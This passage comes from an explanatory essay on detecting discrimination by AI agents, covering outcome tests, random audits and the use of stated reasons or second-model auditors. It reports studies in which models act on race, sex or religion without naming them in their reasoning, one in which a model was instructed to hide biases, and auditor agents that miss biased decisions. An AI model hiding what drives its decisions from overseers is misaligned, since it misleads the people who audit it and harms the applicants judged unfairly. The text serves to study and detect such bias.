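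The earlier search example shows when the robust test works. Suppose officers stopped 100 people from each group and searched 20 from B, 10 with a 60 per cent chance of carrying contraband and 10 with a 90 per cent chance. The people they didn't search had almost no chance of carrying any. If they searched 10 people from A, all at 60 per cent, then A had both fewer searches and a lower success rate. These two comparisons conflict, so the test is correctly inconclusive. If they instead searched 30 people from A, all at 60 per cent, the test wrongly finds bias against A. The ratio of B to A falls from 80 to 70 among the unsearched to 10 to 30 at 60 per cent, then rises to 10 to none at 90 per cent, which violates the test's assumption.

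Such failures are most likely when one group is much easier to judge than the other. Gaebler and Goel found that the assumption held approximately in data on loans, bail, police stops and law-school admissions, although they had to estimate each person's risk from incomplete records. In simulations based on these data, the robust test was nearly always right when it reached a conclusion, while the ordinary outcome test often indicated bias against the group that was actually favoured.

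Gaebler and Goel then applied the robust test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies in 2022. It indicated discrimination in searches against Black people at 33 agencies and against Hispanic people at 32. The ordinary test suggested bias against white people, relative to Black people, at about a third of the agencies. In North Carolina, both rates pointed to bias against Black drivers in 57 of the 100 departments, but the robust test would be inconclusive in 42, including Raleigh. They also warn that the test doesn't measure how large the bias is.

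For agents, the main drawback is that the robust test needs selection rates, so the auditor again needs a log of the choice set.

### Accurate stereotypes can pass

Even a perfect estimate of the bar would miss one kind of discrimination. In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) applied the robust test to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that makes its rejected submissions public. They studied 10,416 papers from 2019 to 2025 with review scores near the bar for acceptance. Among papers with the same scores, those without an author from a top-25 institution were accepted 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often.

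If the conference held these papers to a higher bar, both the accepted and the rejected ones should have done better afterwards than other papers that received the same decision. The researchers looked at measures such as citations and where rejected papers were eventually published. Across 27 tests covering institution, country and gender, they found no reliable sign of a higher bar. But citations and later publication can depend on an author's prestige, so these measures could hide a higher bar.

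The review was supposed to be anonymous, but the gap between institutions was 3.4 points among papers whose authors could be identified from an earlier online version, and 0.2 points among the rest. This may be because the people making the final decisions used an author's institution as a guide to quality. If that guide was accurate, borderline papers from both groups of institutions would turn out equally well, and an outcome test would find no bias.

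For the same reason, a fraud agent that treats a typical B name as a warning sign could pass if B customers did commit more fraud. This would still be disparate treatment, which a replay test with swapped names could reveal. If the agent overestimated fraud among B customers, it would check them at a lower true risk than A customers. Gaebler and Goel count this as a double standard even if it is unintentional.

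### Results that nobody sees

ICLR is unusual because anyone can look up what happened to a rejected paper. A rejected borrower never gets a chance to repay the loan, so an auditor can measure how an agent's loans turned out, but not how many good borrowers it missed. If the agent selects nobody from group B, there are no B results to compare, so an outcome test can't examine discrimination that excludes the whole group.

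This can also keep an agent from correcting its mistakes. If it wrongly predicts that B customers will ignore its offers and stops contacting them, it will never receive the replies that would prove it wrong.

### When the recorded result is skewed

A well-known case from 2019 shows that an audit's conclusion can depend heavily on which result the auditor measures. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The software, which didn't use race, predicted each patient's medical costs on the assumption that patients with the highest costs had the greatest need.

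The software looked fair when judged by cost but not when judged by health. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, but at the score where patients automatically qualified for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions, probably in part because they had more trouble getting care, so they had to be sicker to reach the same score. Because the software had scored everyone, the researchers could avoid the problem with averages by comparing patients right at the cut-off.

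To measure the effect, they simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally sick. This raised the Black share of patients who automatically qualified from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) attributes this increase to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but changing the measure alone had a smaller effect. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the researchers trained a model to predict cost, and 26.7 per cent when they trained one to predict chronic conditions. The manufacturer later confirmed the problem in its national data. A version that predicted a combination of health and cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same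 score, by 84 per cent.

An agent's own actions can skew results too. If it gives reminders and fee waivers only to A borrowers, they may repay more often because of that help. Similarly, investigators who look harder at B's claims will find more fraud there, which makes the agent's suspicions about B seem more accurate than they were. Before comparing results, auditors should check that people received the same treatment after selection.

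### Selecting a few people at random

An operator can learn some of the missing results by acting on a small random share of the people its agent passed over. Suppose a fraud-detection agent passes over 40,000 claims from each of two groups, A and B, and the operator checks a random 1 per cent, or 400 per group. If the operator finds fraud in 24 of the A claims and 8 of the B claims, the agent probably missed about 2,400 fraudulent claims from A and 800 from B.

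This doesn't prove that the agent was lenient towards A, because these are also averages. A might have more claims that fall just below a shared threshold. But the operator can combine the random checks with the agent's own checks, weighted by each claim's chance of being checked, to estimate the risk of fraud for different kinds of claim. It can then use those estimates to run the risk-adjusted regression that Jung and colleagues used for police frisks, this time with evidence about the claims that the agent chose not to check.

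Most random checks will fall on claims that are almost certainly honest. If the agent ranks claims, the operator can learn more about the agent's bar by letting it check the top 60 claims on some randomly chosen days and the top 70 on others. The extra 10 are the marginal claims, like the extra defendants whom a lenient judge releases. In either design, software should make the random choice, and investigators shouldn't know which cases it added, since they might treat those cases differently.

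Whether random selection is acceptable depends on what happens to the people selected. Random sales offers or fee waivers do little harm. A random loan could leave someone with a debt they can't repay, so a lender should limit the experiment to small loans for applicants just below its bar. Random fraud checks burden people whom nobody suspects, but they can be reasonable if a check involves comparing documents rather than freezing an account. The random tax audits that Elzayn and colleagues used are a precedent. Police usually need a legal reason to search someone, so they can't simply search drivers at random.

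Randomising is harder to justify when benefits are scarce, because a random choice may take a place from someone who needs it more. An operator shouldn't randomise who gets urgent medical care. For less urgent help, it could randomise only between people whom the agent ranks almost equally. Choosing one over the other does little harm, and these borderline cases also provide the most information about the threshold for being chosen.

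## Can stated reasons or case-by-case review reveal it?

Paired tests, regressions and outcome tests all need many decisions to show anything, so an operator might prefer to read the agent's explanation of each choice, or have a person or a second model check choices one at a time. Either approach can catch an agent that openly gives a discriminatory reason. Both are much weaker when the agent gives a respectable reason every time, and experiments have found that models often give such reasons.

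### What Lee's agents wrote

In Lee's simulation, the prompt asked each agent to add a sentence of private reasoning to every action. The main experiment didn't save these sentences, so Lee ran all six models again, with the group labels hidden and then visible, and searched the reasoning for the words "Kappa" and "Tilon":

| Model | Reasons naming a group, labels hidden | Reasons naming a group, labels visible | Named a group more often when the target was in | In-group bias in the main experiment |
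|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.0% | 14.2% | the other group | 0.100 |
| Falcon | 0.1% | 12.6% | its own group | 0.046 |
| Mistral | 0.8% | 21.4% | its own group | 0.038 |
| Llama | 1.1% | 30.5% | the other group | 0.033 |
| Gemma | 0.0% | 6.9% | its own group | 0.033 |
| OLMo | 0.2% | 27.4% | the other group | 0.014 |

The fourth column compares 5,020 pairs of turns per model. In each pair, the same agent met a member of each group within a few turns. Lee interprets the mentions in Falcon, Mistral and Gemma as solidarity with the agent's own group, and those in the other three models as a justification for holding back from outsiders. In one example, Qwen3 called a neutral response pragmatic because the two agents came from "rival groups", although the prompt had not described any rivalry.

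Lee concludes that the agents used group membership deliberately. The results are good evidence that the models noticed the labels, but weaker evidence about how they chose. The required format put the reason after the action, so each reason explained a choice the model had already written down. The search also counted every mention of a group, including any that dismissed it as irrelevant.

How often a model named a group doesn't indicate how biased it was either. Ranking the models by these mentions would put OLMo second and Qwen3 fourth, although Qwen3's bias was about seven times as large as OLMo's. The stated reasons add little to the comparison between hidden and visible labels, which had already established that the labels changed the agents' actions.

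A word search would still have given a useful warning in this simulation, because even Gemma named a group about 35 times in a typical run of 500 turns. But someone who read ten of Gemma's reasons at random would have had about an even chance of seeing no group named.

### Biases that models act on without mentioning

Models seem to name race or sex much less often than they name an invented group. Karvonen and Marks examined the written reasoning of three commercial models in hiring tests where the models' decisions had shown a significant gap. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any justification that mentioned race or sex. The researchers then looked at 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex. The model's reasoning never acknowledged either trait.

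Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful on hard problems, where a model needs the steps to reach an answer. A model screening résumés can easily produce a plausible explanation for either decision, because most résumés contain something to praise and something to criticise.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that searches for such biases automatically. The software uses a language model to suggest traits that might affect a decision, then makes two versions of each application that differ in one of those traits. It uses McNemar's test to check whether the trait changes the decision. It counts a bias as unspoken if the model being tested cites the trait in no more than 30 per cent of the responses where the decision changed.

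The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, and found unspoken biases in all of them. The gaps ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. The biases involving sex, race or religion always favoured women or minorities. Some models also favoured formal writing or good English in loan applications, which could disadvantage immigrants.

In one test, software added a sentence about the applicant's religion to 2,500 loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than those from the majority religion. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as decisive when it rejected one applicant, but as outweighed by good credit when it approved the other. It cited religion in only 12 per cent of the responses where the decision changed.

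Models did mention many other influences, such as how close a candidate lived to the job. They also differed in how much they disclosed. Grok 4.1 Fast cited one race-related trait in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary responses, while GPT-4.1 cited it in 6 per cent. But Grok sometimes raised a trait only to call it irrelevant, and the software counted that as a mention too. A model that names a trait has therefore not necessarily reported the trait's influence honestly.

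To check their method, the researchers instructed a Gemma model to apply 40 biases while keeping them out of its reasoning. The method detected 34 of them by comparing the model's decisions, though an overseer reading the reasoning would have found little evidence of them. Training a model to reason at length didn't seem to reduce unspoken biases. On the loan task, a reasoning model had as many as a related model without that training.

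An agent's written reasoning provides some evidence of bias, but it is limited. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared bias in five models' written thinking with bias in their answers and reported correlations below 0.6. Even at 0.6, bias in the thinking would account for only about a third of the variation in the answers' bias. Written reasoning may also become less useful as evidence, since the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

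### A second model as auditor

An operator can also have another model check each decision. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (Arslan, 2026) tested this in a simulated disaster where patients needed scarce hospital beds. Every patient had a "twin" with the same medical condition and history who differed in one trait, such as nationality, religion, body type or brand of phone. In half the runs, a single call to GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, assessed the patient, allocated the bed and audited its own decision. In the other half, nine agents using the same model divided the work, and two of them only audited.

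The experiment covered 2,304 pairs. Twins received different outcomes in 6.9 per cent of the pairs handled by the single agent and 6.1 per cent of those handled by the team. The gap between these rates could easily be chance. Arslan counts every pair with different outcomes as biased, but some may only reflect randomness, and the experiment had no placebo pairs of fully identical twins to check for this.

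Separate auditors objected far more often than the single agent did. The single agent flagged fewer than 1 per cent of its own decisions under each of five policies, one of which was non-discrimination. The separate auditors flagged 7 to 62 per cent, depending on the policy. But 30 per cent of the team's biased outcomes still went undetected, mostly in runs where the auditors could review only one decision per time step. The published percentages imply these counts:

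| | Unlimited reviews | One review per step | One review per step, riskiest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased pairs | 38 | 32 | 24 |
| Reviewed | 38 (100%) | 21 (65.6%) | 22 (91.7%) |
| Detected | 31 | 18 | 19 |
| Undetected | 7 | 14 | 5 |

Overloaded auditors reviewed fewer decisions but judged those they reviewed no less well. They detected 86 per cent of the biased pairs they reviewed, compared with 82 per cent when they had unlimited capacity. Arslan then reran the overloaded episodes with the riskiest decisions first in the queue, which restored most of the lost coverage. The share of all biased pairs detected rose from 56 to 79 per cent, but with so few pairs this increase could be due to chance.

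The detection rates are hard to interpret because Arslan doesn't report how often the auditors flagged twins who had received equal treatment. Suppose 60 of 1,000 pairs are biased, and an auditor flags 82 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. The auditor will correctly flag about 49 pairs and wrongly flag 94, so about two-thirds of the flagged pairs will be unbiased.

The risk-ordered queue is also poorly suited to agents that choose their own recipients. It put a decision first if the rationale mentioned a protected trait or if the patient was denied treatment, so it prioritises bias that appears in a rationale or takes the form of a refusal. Bias rarely appeared in the hiring and loan models' rationales. An agent that offers fee waivers on its own initiative doesn't refuse anyone, because the customers it passes over never made a request. In case 1 of the lending example, the queue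 would give no priority to the agent's waivers and reminders, and it wouldn't include the 800 customers the agent didn't contact.

### Why each choice can be defensible when the pattern is not

Case-by-case review can miss discrimination no matter how many auditors do it. Someone who reviews a single decision asks whether it was reasonable, and when two people are equally suitable, choosing either is reasonable. Suppose the lender's agent chooses 100 times between an A customer and a B customer who deserve a waiver equally, and it picks the A customer 70 times. Someone who reviewed each of those 70 decisions separately would have no grounds to object to any of them.

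One choice contains very little evidence of bias. An agent that picks A 70 per cent of the time is only 0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 1.4 times as likely as a fair agent to pick A on a given occasion. For the whole record, the ratio is

(0.7 ÷ 0.5)⁷⁰ × (0.3 ÷ 0.5)³⁰ ≈ 3,700.

The biased agent is thus about 3,700 times as likely as the fair one to make these 100 choices. A fair agent would have picked A about 50 times, so the bias changed about 20 decisions, but nothing in the files distinguishes those 20 from the other 50 in which the agent picked A.

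Likewise, a reviewer would find nothing wrong with the neutral greeting that one of Lee's agents sent to an outsider just before it complimented a member of its own group. Even the two messages together prove little, because on another run the agent might have complimented the outsider and sent the neutral greeting to the group member.

Accurate reasons can also hide inconsistency. An agent might pass over a customer from group B because of a missed payment, then choose a customer from group A who also missed a payment, citing ten years of loyalty. Both reasons are true and relevant. Bank examiners can catch this unequal treatment because they compare similar files instead of judging each one separately.

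A single case can be enough to show discrimination if the agent says it passed someone over because of their group, or if it breaks a fixed rule. Case-by-case review may be the only option when an agent has made too few decisions for a statistical test.

### What review adds once there is a pattern

Reading cases is much more useful after a test has found a gap, because the reviewer then knows which cases to compare. Arcuschin and colleagues, for example, checked the reasoning in the discordant pairs, where changing the trait had changed the decision.

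Reading individual cases can suggest a cause that the totals don't reveal. Suppose the lender's agent contacts too few B customers. A reviewer compares the files of 30 B customers the agent passed over with those of 30 similar A customers it contacted, and notices that many of the B customers had recently changed address. The auditor can then remove address changes from the files and rerun the agent to test whether they caused the gap.

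The files might instead clear the agent by showing that many of the B customers had asked the lender not to contact them, a fact missing from the auditor's data. The auditor should then add these requests to the data for both groups and repeat the test. If the auditor excused only the B cases that someone happened to read, A customers who made the same request would remain in the comparison.

Stated reasons are also more useful at this stage, because the auditor can check how consistently the agent applies them. Suppose the agent says it passed over 40 B customers because each had missed a payment. If 50 customers in each group had missed one payment, and the agent contacted 30 of those in A but only 10 of those in B, the missed payments can't explain the difference.

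Reviewers who know about a gap may start to see discrimination in every file. To reduce this risk, the auditor can remove the group cues, the agent's decisions and its explanations from the files, then ask the reviewers whom they would have contacted. If the reviewers choose similar numbers from each group but the agent chose mostly customers from group A, it is harder to argue that those customers had better files.

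Review helps less in deciding whom to compensate. In the example of 100 choices, 70 B customers did not get a waiver, about 20 of them because of the bias. The lender can't identify those 20, so to be sure of reaching them it would have to offer waivers to all 70.
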